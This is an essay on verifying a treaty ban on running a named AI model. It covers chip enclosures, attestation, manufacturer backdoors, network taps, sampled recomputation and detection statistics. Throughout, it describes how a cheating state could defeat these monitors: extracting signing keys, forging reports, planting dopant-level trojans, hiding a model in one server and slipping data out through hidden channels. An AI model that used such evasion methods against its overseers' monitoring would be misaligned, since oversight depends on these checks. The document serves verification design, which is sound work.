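An attestation report doesn't show who has physical access to a machine, as *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* notes, so the verifier needs another way to find out. Data centers typically have cameras already. The verifier could add its own, keep the recordings under joint control, and require that nobody approach a server without both sides present. The prover could tamper with cameras in its building, so each one needs its own seal and protected key. But a hall needs far fewer cameras than it has chips, and guards can watch the cameras.

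Repairs offer the best cover for tampering. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which stopped 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused about 330 of these stops, or 78% of the unplanned ones. At the same rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have nearly 40 hardware problems a day. Many of these would not require anyone to open a server, but some would. The safest rule is probably to replace whole units instead of repairing them in place, and to store the old ones under joint seal.

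If half the prover's attempts to extract a key destroy the chip, the prover will ruin about eight chips to get eight keys. The verifier would not notice eight extra failures among the ordinary ones unless it could examine every chip that the prover reported as broken or missing. The prover can also practise on identical chips that aren't on the list, where the verifier won't see its mistakes.

Besides checking the seals, inspectors could take away a few randomly chosen servers, open them and compare the chips with reference samples under a microscope. This would destroy some expensive hardware, so it can cover only a small share of the fleet and is more likely to expose widespread tampering than a single altered server.

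### The flexHEG enclosure

The flexHEG proposal would seal the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor into one enclosure. An attacker would have to break into the enclosure to read the signals between them or feed the guarantee processor false ones. Any attempt to break in should erase both chips' secrets, including the key that signs their statements.

Heat is the main practical difficulty. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which has to escape through a wall that nothing else can pass. Petrie and Aarne offer several ideas:

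- a very thin protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate
- metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool
- a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure, which passes its heat to a second loop at the wall

The size of the enclosure is also undecided. It could surround one chip, a server tray, a rack or even a whole data center. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. They also make inspection easier, since 100,000 chips at 72 per rack need only about 1,400 seals, which one inspector could check in six days. But an attacker who opened one rack would get enough chips for nine copies of *M*. At the failure rate in Meta's training run, each sealed rack would also have about ten hardware problems a year. The prover could include spare chips and leave the broken ones inside, or the two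 sides would have to open and reseal the rack together.

The enclosure had undergone little testing by the time Petrie and Aarne described it in April 2025. They listed its development as future work and estimated that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods would take 2 to 10 person-years, with usable results in one to three years. Ideally, an outside team would then try to defeat it. The flexHEG prototype they mention measures a chip's power use and does not test an enclosure. A related device, which detects intrusion by sending radio waves through an enclosure, had been tested only against metal probes. These results are too limited to show what a state laboratory could do, and states that can open such enclosures have little reason to say so publicly.

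### Certified security modules

Banks have for decades used *hardware security modules*, small computers that store keys and sign messages inside a sealed protective casing. The US standard FIPS 140 grades them from level 1 to level 4, and a level 4 casing must detect and respond to intrusion from any direction. Petrie and Aarne found four level 4 devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, but it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state.

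Researchers at Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM device by attacking its software rather than its casing. FlexHEG could have the same weakness, since a strong enclosure doesn't help if an attacker can make the software inside release the key.

These modules show that sealed hardware can work commercially for years. But their makers reveal little about how the protection works, and that secrecy probably helps keep attackers out. A treaty device would need an open design so that both states could check it for hidden flaws, but attackers could then study the design too.

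The prover could better protect its chips' signing keys today by putting them in certified modules. But a module can sign only the information it receives, so if the AI chip sat outside the casing, the prover could send the module false readings and get a genuine signature on them. The casing therefore has to enclose the chip too, and engineers have far less experience enclosing hardware that draws hundreds of watts and exchanges terabytes of data each second.

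### Stronger enclosures or permanent guards

Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that could resist even highly motivated states. They are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but accept that early versions may be less secure. Petrie and Aarne say the enclosure doesn't have to be perfect, as long as cheating costs more than it is worth. They concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

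That unknown cost is less of a deterrent to running *M* than to large-scale training. Suppose that opening a one-chip enclosure without leaving a trace costs $10 million. Opening 10,000 for a training run would cost $100 billion, which should deter anyone. Opening eight to run *M* would cost $80 million, well within the budget of RAND's top category. An enclosure could therefore be good enough to enforce a limit on training but not a strict ban on one model.

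The opposing view is that the chips will always need physical guarding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for tamper evidence backed by inspection, as in nuclear safeguards, rather than a chip that no state can open. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* advises engineers to plan for the hardware root of trust to fail eventually, because researchers have broken one generation after another. The designers who want to do without chips that both sides trust go further and do not rely on the chip's own signature as evidence.

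The case for guarding is stronger under a strict ban, but better enclosures would make guarding much cheaper. The verifier has to check often enough that the prover cannot open a unit, take what it wants and restore the unit between checks. If this takes 15 minutes, as it apparently can with an unsealed server, the verifier needs to observe continuously. If a good enclosure extended the time to two weeks, checking every unit weekly would be enough to notice one that was missing or damaged. Nobody has published how long a state laboratory would need, so the two governments would have to pay skilled teams to attack the enclosure and set the interval between checks well below the fastest team's time.

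The interval would also have to shrink over time as the prover learns. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that AI chips stay in use for only about three years, and that a new generation with different protections would force attackers to start again. Using several designs at once would limit how many chips any one method of attack could open. Both measures make a large breach less likely, but the prover could concentrate on the weakest design in the fleet, so the verifier should guard the servers with that design more closely than the rest.

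## Trusting the makers of the chips and their keys

Even a chip that no laboratory can break into may produce false reports, because its manufacturer decided what the chip does and vouched for the key that signs the reports. A manufacturer that cooperates with the prover could give it a signing key, which the prover would otherwise have to steal.

Governments can pressure companies in their territory. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* assumes the worst case, in which a state and all its domestic companies act together. On that assumption, a certificate from a chipmaker in the prover's country is no stronger evidence than the prover's own claim.

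### What a manufacturer could do

The manufacturer can create credentials for a GPU that doesn't exist, using only an ordinary computer. It generates a key pair, signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a GPU, and gives the secret key to its government. A laptop with that key can then forge reports as it could with a stolen key, without anyone having to tamper with a chip.

The verifier can block this by checking certificates against the identifiers that inspectors recorded on their first visit, because a certificate for an invented chip matches none of them. The manufacturer would instead need copies of the keys in the real chips, which it can easily keep if it generates the keys on its own equipment and loads them into the chips at the factory. It is safer for each chip to generate a new key in front of the inspectors, but the manufacturer also designed the circuit that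 picks the random numbers for that key. If the circuit secretly limits the choice to 4 billion possibilities, the manufacturer can try them all to find the key.

The manufacturer also writes the chip's firmware. A special version could report the expected hashes no matter what it loads next. That version's own hash would reveal it only if the chip's permanent code recorded the hash correctly, and the manufacturer wrote that code too. The verifier could ask for the source code of each firmware version, compile it and check that the hash matches.

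Circuits are much harder to check than code. A hidden function might respond only to a secret 128-bit signal, and a tester who tried a billion signals per second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

### Whose chips, and in whose data center

The danger depends on who made the chips and who owns them:

| Chips | What the verifier fears from the maker | What the owner fears from the maker |
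|---|---|---|
| American, in China | Little, unless China has influenced the maker | Tracking, remote shutdown, stolen secrets, false accusations |
| Chinese, in China | False reports that hide *M* | Little |
| American, in the United States | False reports that hide *M* | Little |

A manufacturer that can forge a report clearing a server can also forge one that falsely incriminates it. An American company under pressure could sign a false report that a Chinese server had loaded *M*, and China would find it hard to disprove.

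An American verifier has the opposite problem with Huawei's Ascend chips, because their owner and manufacturer answer to the same government. Cankaya would treat any processor as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made and assembled it in its own country. Under this rule, a signed report from an Ascend chip counts only as a statement by the prover. The report is still useful because it commits the prover to a detailed account that other evidence may contradict. A Chinese verifier would have to treat reports from Nvidia chips in American data centers the same way.

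In theory, each state could run the other's chips, so that every report came from a chip made by the verifier's own manufacturer. Both states would then have to accept the risks of tracking and remote shutdown, which China has already objected to.

### The dispute over the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over concerns that the chip could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature (English version of the notice in Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*). Neither point showed that the H20 contained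 such a function. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit proof (Yicai, *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks*, 2025).

The regulator was in effect asking Nvidia to prove a negative. Nvidia answered publicly in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denying that its chips had any of these and arguing that they never should. Its main example was the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users lost confidence. Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. But it accepted optional monitoring software that customers control.

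The statement explained why a backdoor would be bad for Nvidia's business, but gave Chinese engineers nothing to test. It is hard to say what would have satisfied them. Even the complete designs, which Nvidia would be very reluctant to hand over, wouldn't show that the finished chips matched them.

American plans for tracking have advanced since then. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring tool that can show which country a chip is in. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives passed a version of the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether exported AI chips had been diverted. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would satisfy the bill, so it doesn't require a built-in feature.

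The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia had privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

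In July, China objected to a plan to add three chip measures to the annual US defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three such bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since it was among the three under consideration in November.

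Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for foreign companies that rent out its chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, describes the wider compliance program as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The requirement doesn't contradict the 2025 denial, because Fleet Intelligence is openly announced software and not a hidden circuit. But Nvidia had used the word "optional" to distinguish acceptable tools from backdoors, and the software is no longer optional for those companies. A Chinese data-center owner could reasonably worry about what the US government might require next.

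A manufacturer can also come under pressure from abroad. In the fall of 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese executive had targeted Nvidia's chief executive and passed information to Beijing. *AI and spies* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the allegations baseless. The allegations concerned information and chip smuggling, not tampering with chips or keys. Still, an American verifier should not assume that an American chipmaker is beyond China's reach.

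### Why taking chips apart is not enough

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. Inspectors have to strip away the chip's layers to see them all, which destroys the chip, and they learn nothing certain about any other chip. They also need a trustworthy copy of the design to compare the chip with.

Even a perfect picture of the wiring could miss sabotage. Transistors work because the manufacturer adds traces of other elements, called dopants, to tiny areas of the silicon. Cankaya cites research showing that someone in the factory could plant a flaw by changing only the dopants. This adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

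In that research, published in 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues applied the method to the design of an Intel random number generator. The altered circuit still passed its tests, but an attacker who knew about the change could predict its output. A chip with such a generator could produce the kind of guessable signing key described above. Another team later showed that special microscope techniques can reveal such changes, but inspectors would have to use them on the altered circuit of an altered chip.

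A flaw can also be part of the official design, so even a chip that matches the design exactly will have it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the NSA deliberately introduced subtle weaknesses into two US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone could read those standards, but that alone did not settle whether they were safe.

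### The lesson from nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have long had a similar problem. They can identify a warhead by its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about its design. Researchers therefore developed *information barriers*, devices that take the measurement, analyze it internally and show only a yes or a no. The state that owns the warhead fears that the device will leak the measurement, while the inspectors fear that it will show a yes regardless of what it measures.

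Cankaya describes two such systems. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. TRIS used custom hardware to do one fixed task, analyzing a compressed radiation spectrum. A group at Princeton went further and built a device around the 6502, a 1975 processor with only a few thousand transistors. The processor's designers could hardly have planted a backdoor for a use nobody had imagined at the time.

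Even so, according to Cankaya, three decades of work produced no jointly trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple custom chips. One review found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. An information barrier only has to output a single yes or no, while an AI chip runs almost any program and has about 20 million times as many transistors as a 6502. States are therefore very unlikely to agree that a whole GPU is trustworthy. They have a better chance if the part that both must trust is very small, and researchers have proposed two ways to make it so.

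### Designing and building the trusted part together

The flexHEG proposal would leave the AI chip as it is and concentrate trust in the guarantee processor and its enclosure. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to set a standard for both. It could begin with existing commercial security hardware, but they expect this hardware to be too weak. Chipmakers hurry to release new products, buyers can rarely judge how secure those products are, and the security features are often mixed in with the maker's other secret circuits.

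Open designs avoid some of these problems, and Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan and Caliptra as promising examples. OpenTitan is a design for a complete security chip. Google and its partners made it public in 2019, and commercial production began in 2025. Caliptra is a smaller block that chipmakers can build into their own processors as a root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced it in 2022, and its first full version came out in 2024.

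Both are therefore well past the planning stage, but they cover only part of what a guarantee processor needs. Neither was designed to meter an AI chip's work or repeat samples of its calculations. An open root of trust inside a closed GPU also can't show what the rest of the GPU does. Aarne and Petrie add that open projects usually have little money, but that governments could easily give them more.

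If reviewing an existing design doesn't satisfy both states, they could create a new one together and justify every choice to each other. A participant who wanted to add a weakness would have to invent a convincing reason for it. Aarne and Petrie think existing designs may be good enough for the processor and its software, because experts can check their logic mathematically. The states are more likely to need to design a new enclosure together, because physical protection is a less developed science.

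The two states would then have to oversee production. Aarne and Petrie's measures include:

- locking factory machines to the approved design, so that any change needs the international body's permission
- placing cameras and observers from each side in every facility, and checking staff for links to intelligence agencies
- sending the processors to randomly chosen test sites that the manufacturer doesn't run
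- testing about one finished device in 1,000 much more thoroughly, with detailed imaging of the chip
- distributing the rest to customers at random, so that nobody can arrange to buy a compromised batch

The hardest objection to answer is that an open design shows only what the chip is supposed to be, and someone in the factory could still alter the dopants. Aarne and Petrie reply that a saboteur would have to get past several largely independent safeguards, any of which might reveal the sabotage.

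This reply is convincing for large-scale sabotage. Under the sampling formula used for the workload record, testing one device in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of including at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance is only 0.8% if eight devices are compromised, the number in a server that could run *M*. Inspectors would have to test about 31% of all production to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those eight, and the imaging destroys the chips.

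Distributing the devices at random doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a saboteur compromises 1,000 devices in a million and the prover receives 100,000 of the million. About 100 of the prover's devices will be compromised, which is enough to run 12 copies of *M* if the saboteur has told the prover how to recognize them. For a strict ban, the observers inside the factory therefore matter more than the tests on finished chips.

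For states that can't cooperate so closely, Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with two guarantee processors, one made by each side. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be useless unless the other had a matching one. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps one side's enclosure inside the other's. In their illustrative figures, the security measures might then add 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%.

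In another version, each side makes the enclosures for the other side's chips, so each has a reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have each side make the other's guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing system might let one state restrict the other's chips.

### Letting each side use its own processors

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on building complex chips that both states trust. Each state would use its own processors, and a result would count only if both states' processors agreed. The two sides would jointly inspect only simple optical parts, such as fiber splitters and *data diodes*. A fiber splitter can be just two glass fibers fused together so that light from one enters both, and a data diode lets light travel in only one direction. Neither part contains logic that could hide a function, and inspectors can take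 one to a laboratory without warning.

For a sampled entry in the workload record, the check would work roughly like this:

1. The verifier sends its request through a data diode into a guarded room in the prover's data center. The sending device has a laser but no detector, and the receiving device has a detector but no laser.
2. The prover supplies the question, the recorded answer, the weights and the settings. Splitters deliver identical copies to at least three computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
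3. Each computer checks the data against the earlier commitments, re-runs *P* and compares the result with the recorded answer.
4. The computers' verdicts are compared. If they differ, no verdict leaves the room and the two sides investigate.
5. If they agree, the verdict passes through the prover's equipment, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back again and changes its timing. This removes any message that the verifier's computer has hidden in the light.
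6. A splitter sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to the verifier's computer, which confirms that the prover hasn't changed the verdict.

Neither state has to trust the other's certificates, and the chips under inspection can come from any maker, including Nvidia and Huawei. The verifier's computer could still leak one bit through a deliberately wrong verdict, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to allow before they investigate the computer.

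A state may not fully trust even its own fast AI chips, because they are too complex to check. Cankaya would put a small, simple computer in charge of the fast chip. The small computer passes on the question but withholds the recorded answer, then compares the two answers itself, so a compromised fast chip has no access to the answer it would need to fake. The prover might try to hide the recorded answer in the question for the chip to find, so it would be wise to repeat the work on fast chips from different makers. The research system TrustGuard suggests that the controlling part can be small. Its checker repeats a processor's arithmetic before releasing any output, and the prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

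For a ban on *M*, the most serious objection is that this arrangement checks only the evidence that enters the room. The prover's own AI chips remain untrusted, and a copy of *M* in a single server might leave no trace in the record and very little in the network traffic. Cankaya responds by adding other defenses, including memory wipes, accounting for the chips' capacity and physical guards. To stay hidden, a prover has to get past all of them every time. This is a good answer if *M* runs for months, but a weaker one if a small team needs it only for an afternoon.

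Nobody has built the complete system either. Cankaya presents it as a working draft and still asks how to install and power the computers securely.

Despite Cankaya's advice to give up on shared chips, the two proposals are similar in that flexHEG with two guarantee processors also compares the outputs of rival hardware. They differ mainly in where they make the comparison. FlexHEG would make it beside every AI chip, which might require 100,000 sealed enclosures. Cankaya's version needs a room with perhaps three racks of equipment, which is far easier to guard. However, a guarantee processor could observe work that stays inside a server and never reaches a network cable.

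Cankaya's version would also be available sooner, since it aims to use existing parts and be ready within weeks or months of a decision. Two states that wanted an agreement soon would probably have to start with it and develop a joint guarantee processor over the following years.

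## Judging a declared shutdown: a worked example

Suppose the prover declares that the named model *M*, which has a trillion weights, did not run at one data center from March 1 to May 31. The site has 10,000 AI chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, in 1,250 eight-chip servers. It served permitted models throughout those 92 days. How much of the declaration could a verifier sign?

### How much the verifier can afford to miss

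If the verifier accounts for 99% of the chips, 100 are still unaccounted for. A bare copy of *M* fits on six chips, so those 100 could hold 16 copies, or 33 if the owner compressed the weights to 4 bits. To rule out even one copy by counting chips alone, the verifier can leave at most five unaccounted for, which means accounting for more than 99.94% of the site. For the 4-bit version, which needs three chips, it can leave at most two.

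The location of the missing capacity also matters. Suppose the verifier has located every chip but can't explain 1% of the memory on each one. That leaves 1.92 gigabytes per chip, so the prover would have to scatter *M* over 521 chips in at least 66 servers and pass every token through all of them. This would be very slow and create a lot of traffic between servers. The agreement should therefore limit the unexplained memory in each server as well as in the whole site.

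A limit on training would be much easier to check. Gloria Z estimates that 100 hidden chips would need 116 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is longer than the whole period. But the same chips could start running *M* as soon as its weights had loaded.

### What a hidden copy could do

The speed at which chips read their memory limits how much one copy can write. Six MI300X chips read about 31.8 terabytes per second. With two conversations of 128,000 tokens each, they have to read about 1,130 gigabytes to add one token to each conversation, so they can do this 28 times per second. At that rate, two AI agents working nonstop on long tasks can write 4.9 million tokens a day, or about 3.6 million words.

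The chips work more efficiently when conversations are shorter. The same memory holds 73 conversations of 4,000 tokens, which together could produce up to 174 million tokens a day. If the model is writing for each user a tenth of the time, one copy could serve about 730 people, and 16 copies could serve nearly 12,000. Real software would fall short of these limits, although a model that uses only some of its weights for each token could exceed them.

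*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* raises the question of what scale of hidden use would be consequential, but does not answer it. The answer depends on why the rival wanted *M* switched off. A copy with 730 users hardly matters if the rival feared losing a commercial race, but if it feared that *M* would find flaws in its military software, two agents working for three months might be enough to find them. One copy could also write 16 billion tokens of training data in that time, which the prover could use to pass some of *M*'s skill to a permitted model.

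What the prover could run on other chips also matters. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a verified US–China agreement, assumes that about 99% of AI-relevant computing is in large data centers that states could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary. If the verifier can't monitor the remaining 1%, a prover that wants only two agents can run them there. Spending heavily to exclude the last copy from the listed chips would then add little security, though a looser limit would still prevent large-scale use.

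### The chips as sold in 2026

With signed reports alone, a careful verifier could probably state no more than this: "Each time we asked, the key of every listed chip signed a fresh report of approved firmware, and the virtual machines' reports listed only approved software and weights." The statement refers to keys rather than the chips themselves because the prover may have copied the keys, and it leaves open whether *M* ran.

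To add that claim, the verifier would have to assume all of the following:

- The prover has not extracted any keys.
- The chipmaker has not helped the prover.
- The measurements include every setting that matters.
- The approved software kept running between reports, on every chip.

Attacks like TEE.fail make the first assumption unreasonable when a state holds the machines.

Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. It classes attestation based on commercial enclaves as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no basic research. A version that could withstand attack by a state still needs research and development. Ansari rates enclaves low partly because of a 2025 finding that they couldn't protect work spread over several GPUs. Nvidia's Blackwell generation has removed that limitation but is still vulnerable to physical attack. The H100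 also has counters that could meter its work at little cost. Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against a determined attacker, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

Physical inspection is the most dependable part of this set-up. Ansari rates it deployable now, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately if the prover let them in. At two minutes per seal, one inspector could check all 1,250 servers in just over five working days. The check would show that the chips were still there, but not what they were running.

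If the verifier needs a statement about *M* immediately, the prover will have to switch chips off. Guards, seals and electricity meters could support the claim that these chips had no power from March 1 to May 31. The prover could switch off only part of the site and offer weaker evidence for the rest, but the verifier could then rule out *M* only on the chips without power.

### The same chips with added monitors

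The two sides could keep the chips and add network taps, memory challenges, regular wipes, guards and a sealed room for re-running sampled work. The verifier could then quantify its confidence.

Suppose the verifier checks 3,000 equal slices of recorded chip time every day for 92 days, or 276,000 in total, and finds no false entry. By the sampling formula, it would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one if more than about 0.0011% of the record were false. The site has 22 million chip-hours in the period, so 0.0011% is about 240 chip-hours, or 30 hours on one eight-chip server.

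The verifier could therefore sign: "If false entries had covered more than 240 chip-hours, we would probably have found one. All the outgoing traffic we sampled matched recorded work, and no server we tested had room for *M* beside its declared contents." This statement is much stronger, but it doesn't rule out that someone used *M* for an afternoon.

It also assumes that the listed chips produced the recorded answers themselves, rather than running *M* while other chips did the permitted work. It further assumes that nobody carried *M*'s answers out by an unmonitored route, and that the memory challenges are fast enough to expose data held in another server. The taps designed by Cankaya and colleagues supply only raw evidence of what the chips did. Someone still has to decide whether that work was allowed and look for undeclared chips.

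Where the taps sit affects how far *M*'s answers could travel unseen. Cankaya suggests that each tapped zone could be as small as a few hundred chips for inference, because the heaviest traffic would stay inside the zone. The example site could have 40 zones of 250 chips. A copy of *M* would still fit inside one server, but its answers would have to cross a tap to reach anyone outside the zone, unless they left through a hidden channel.

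Much of this equipment isn't ready. Amodo, the hardware firm with the H200 pilot, has graded the 17 engineering projects that Plan A's network taps and recomputation would need. According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for the same approach, Amodo rated four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one, memory wipes, as uncertain. These add up to 18, so at least one count must be wrong or overlap with another. The active projects included methods for re-running work. Nobody had started on the new types of tap, and security for the checking machines was not on track.

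Blocking hidden channels is also behind schedule. Cankaya notes that existing power-line filters good enough to protect government secrets are made in small numbers and mostly assembled and tested by hand. A treaty would need cheaper filters that factories could mass-produce. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A goes from immature prototypes to mutual site inspections.

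The verifier may therefore be able to check the recorded work well before it can check outgoing traffic and spare memory. But a clean record alone would not rule out unrecorded use of *M*.

### New chips with guarantee processors

A guarantee processor sealed in with each chip could support a claim very close to the original: "From March 1 to May 31, every listed chip ran only software and weights on the allow-list, and none ran *M* or a derived copy." The processor would monitor its chip directly, so it could detect a copy that stayed inside one server and sent almost nothing over the network.

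For the sentence to be true, the prover must not have opened even the few enclosures that *M* needs. The factory must have built the processors as designed, their firmware must have no flaw the prover can exploit, and the readings they take from the AI chip's memory must be genuine. The allow-list must also contain no disguised copies of *M*.

Ansari points out that putting all the enforcement in one processor makes it easier to protect but also creates a single point of failure. A prover that deceived the processor could run *M* while every report remained clean. Keeping some taps and guards after installing the new chips would be wise, because they would not fail for the same reason as the processor.

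Ansari classes guarantee processors as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. All data entering or leaving an AI chip would have to pass through them, but nobody has published how much they would slow the chip down. Ansari rates the mechanisms most needed for treaty verification as the least mature.

### Cost and time

Assume the example site cost $500 million, including $300 million for the chips. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's cost at its outer boundary and about 0.2% to 1.5% on its internal links. The later system overview sets a target for the whole monitoring system of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The figures for guarantee processors use Aarne and Petrie's illustrative 5% to 10% of the chip price.

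| Set-up | Added equipment for this site | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips as sold | Very little, mainly seals and cameras | Inspections immediately; signed reports on all served models probably later |
| Added monitors | Under $50,000 for outer taps, $1 million to $7.5 million for internal ones; ideally under $5 million for everything | Weeks or months as a target, once the parts exist |
| Guarantee processors | $15 million to $30 million, besides the new chips and a development program of $10 million to $100 million | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then up to 4 more to become widespread |

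Most of the cost of the first set-up would be staff to inspect the site and review the prover's software. Remote location checks would add little, since Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmark servers. Rodriguez and Cox say Plan A's initial verification hardware would cost billions of dollars worldwide, but less than ten billion.

Lost work could cost the prover more than the monitors do. If every server needed the 43 minutes that samdorey estimated for wiping one compute tray, excluding its disks, a daily wipe would lose as much work as leaving 300 of the 10,000 chips idle.

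"Weeks or months" is Cankaya's goal for the design, not a forecast. Amodo's grades suggest that the full system would take considerably longer from today, though simple taps could be installed sooner. The estimate for guarantee processors may be too pessimistic for a single site. It includes four extra years for new chips to spread through the industry, but two governments could send the first batch to the sites that worried them most. The prover would then have to replace 10,000 working chips early, at a cost of about $300 million.

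Ansari also warns that time to act is limited. Requiring new features is easier while only a few companies can make advanced chips, and that concentration may not last through years of development. Losing it would matter less for a site whose owner has agreed to install the devices, but it could make chips outside the agreement harder to control.

### Deterring a prover that wants to stay hidden

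None of these set-ups makes it physically impossible to run *M* for an hour. A verifier may not need that much. Cankaya borrows the *covert adversary* model from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, which assumes that a cheater wants to avoid being caught. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating, the prover has no reason to cheat when

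*p* × *C* > *G*.

Take one eight-chip server that runs *M* while the record lists a permitted model. With 3,000 random checks a day across the site, the chances are:

| Time that *M* runs | Chance of detection | How large *C* must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9.5% | More than 10.5 times *G* |
| 6 hours | 45% | More than 2.2 times *G* |
| 1 day | 91% | More than 1.1 times *G* |

The prover's gain from cheating usually grows with time as well, so the hour at the top of the table may not be worth much. Repeated cheating is much riskier than a single attempt. In a simulation in *Fides*, a device that hid one forbidden training step had about a 46% chance of being caught in each reporting period, and more than a 99.7% chance of being caught by the tenth.

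Combining several kinds of monitoring can raise *p* further. Three independent checks that each catch half of all attempts would together catch 87.5%. But the checks may not be independent, because a corrupt guard who lets someone tamper with the taps could also let them tamper with the cameras.

Cankaya acknowledges that the prover can practise in secret on a replica of the monitoring system and attack the real one only once the method works reliably. This would make *p* much lower than the verifier had calculated. The model also assumes that leaders weigh the risks sensibly and that *C* is large. During a war, or if *M* could provide a decisive advantage, a government might accept almost any penalty. The model is therefore more convincing for routine cheating in peacetime than for a single use in a crisis.

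### Telling a fault from a violation

Deterrence also depends on how the verifier responds to an alarm. If the prover can blame a malfunction and the verifier accepts this excuse two times out of three, a 45% chance of detection becomes a 15% chance of punishment. But treating every error as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

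False alarms would be common. If one honest entry in 10,000 fails its check, the site would have about 28 such failures in 92 days, and 26% of honest days would include at least one. If the verifier had thought that *M* ran on one day in 100, an alarm should raise its estimate for that day to only about 3.5%, so an accusation at this point would almost certainly be wrong. Current sensors like Kimpson's could cause many more false alarms.

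Cankaya distinguishes three outcomes of a check. The prover fails if it can't produce the data behind a commitment or if the data doesn't match it. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a false record, wrongly logged settings or a technical problem. If the checking computers disagree with one another, they release no verdict and the two sides examine the computers.

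A mismatch in the re-run is the hardest of these to interpret, but a few further tests could narrow down the cause:

1. Repeat the check on another machine. If the answer now matches, the fault was probably in the original checking machine.
2. Compare the logged settings with the site's other records. If the prover logged the wrong software version, the right one should reproduce the answer.
3. Look at where the tokens differ. A brief memory error will often affect only a few, while text from *M* should disagree with the permitted model's choices throughout.
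4. Check 20 more entries from the same server and hour. If the first failure was a random fault, there is a 99.8% chance that all 20 will pass. If *M* produced even a tenth of that hour's entries, there is an 88% chance that at least one will fail.

The extra samples are especially useful because they come from where cheating would be most visible. They would help less if the prover had used *M* for only one answer.

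Some mismatches will remain unexplained, and each one weakens the statement the verifier can sign. If every mismatch were explained, the verifier could state with 95% confidence that false entries cover at most the equivalent of 30 hours on one server. With five unexplained, that limit would rise to about 105 hours, because any of the five might have come from *M*.

The two sides need to settle how they will handle such cases before the period begins, when neither knows which of them the rules will favor. They should agree on:

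- how often honest equipment fails, based on joint tests
- how long the prover has to produce missing data
- what extra information the verifier may see at each stage of an investigation
- how many unexplained mismatches are acceptable
- who decides if the two sides still disagree, and whether the server stays off in the meantime

The joint tests have a precedent in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, which Amodo cites as a model. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. AI engineers could similarly run permitted work, deliberate faults and staged violations on the same servers and see whether each side can tell them apart.

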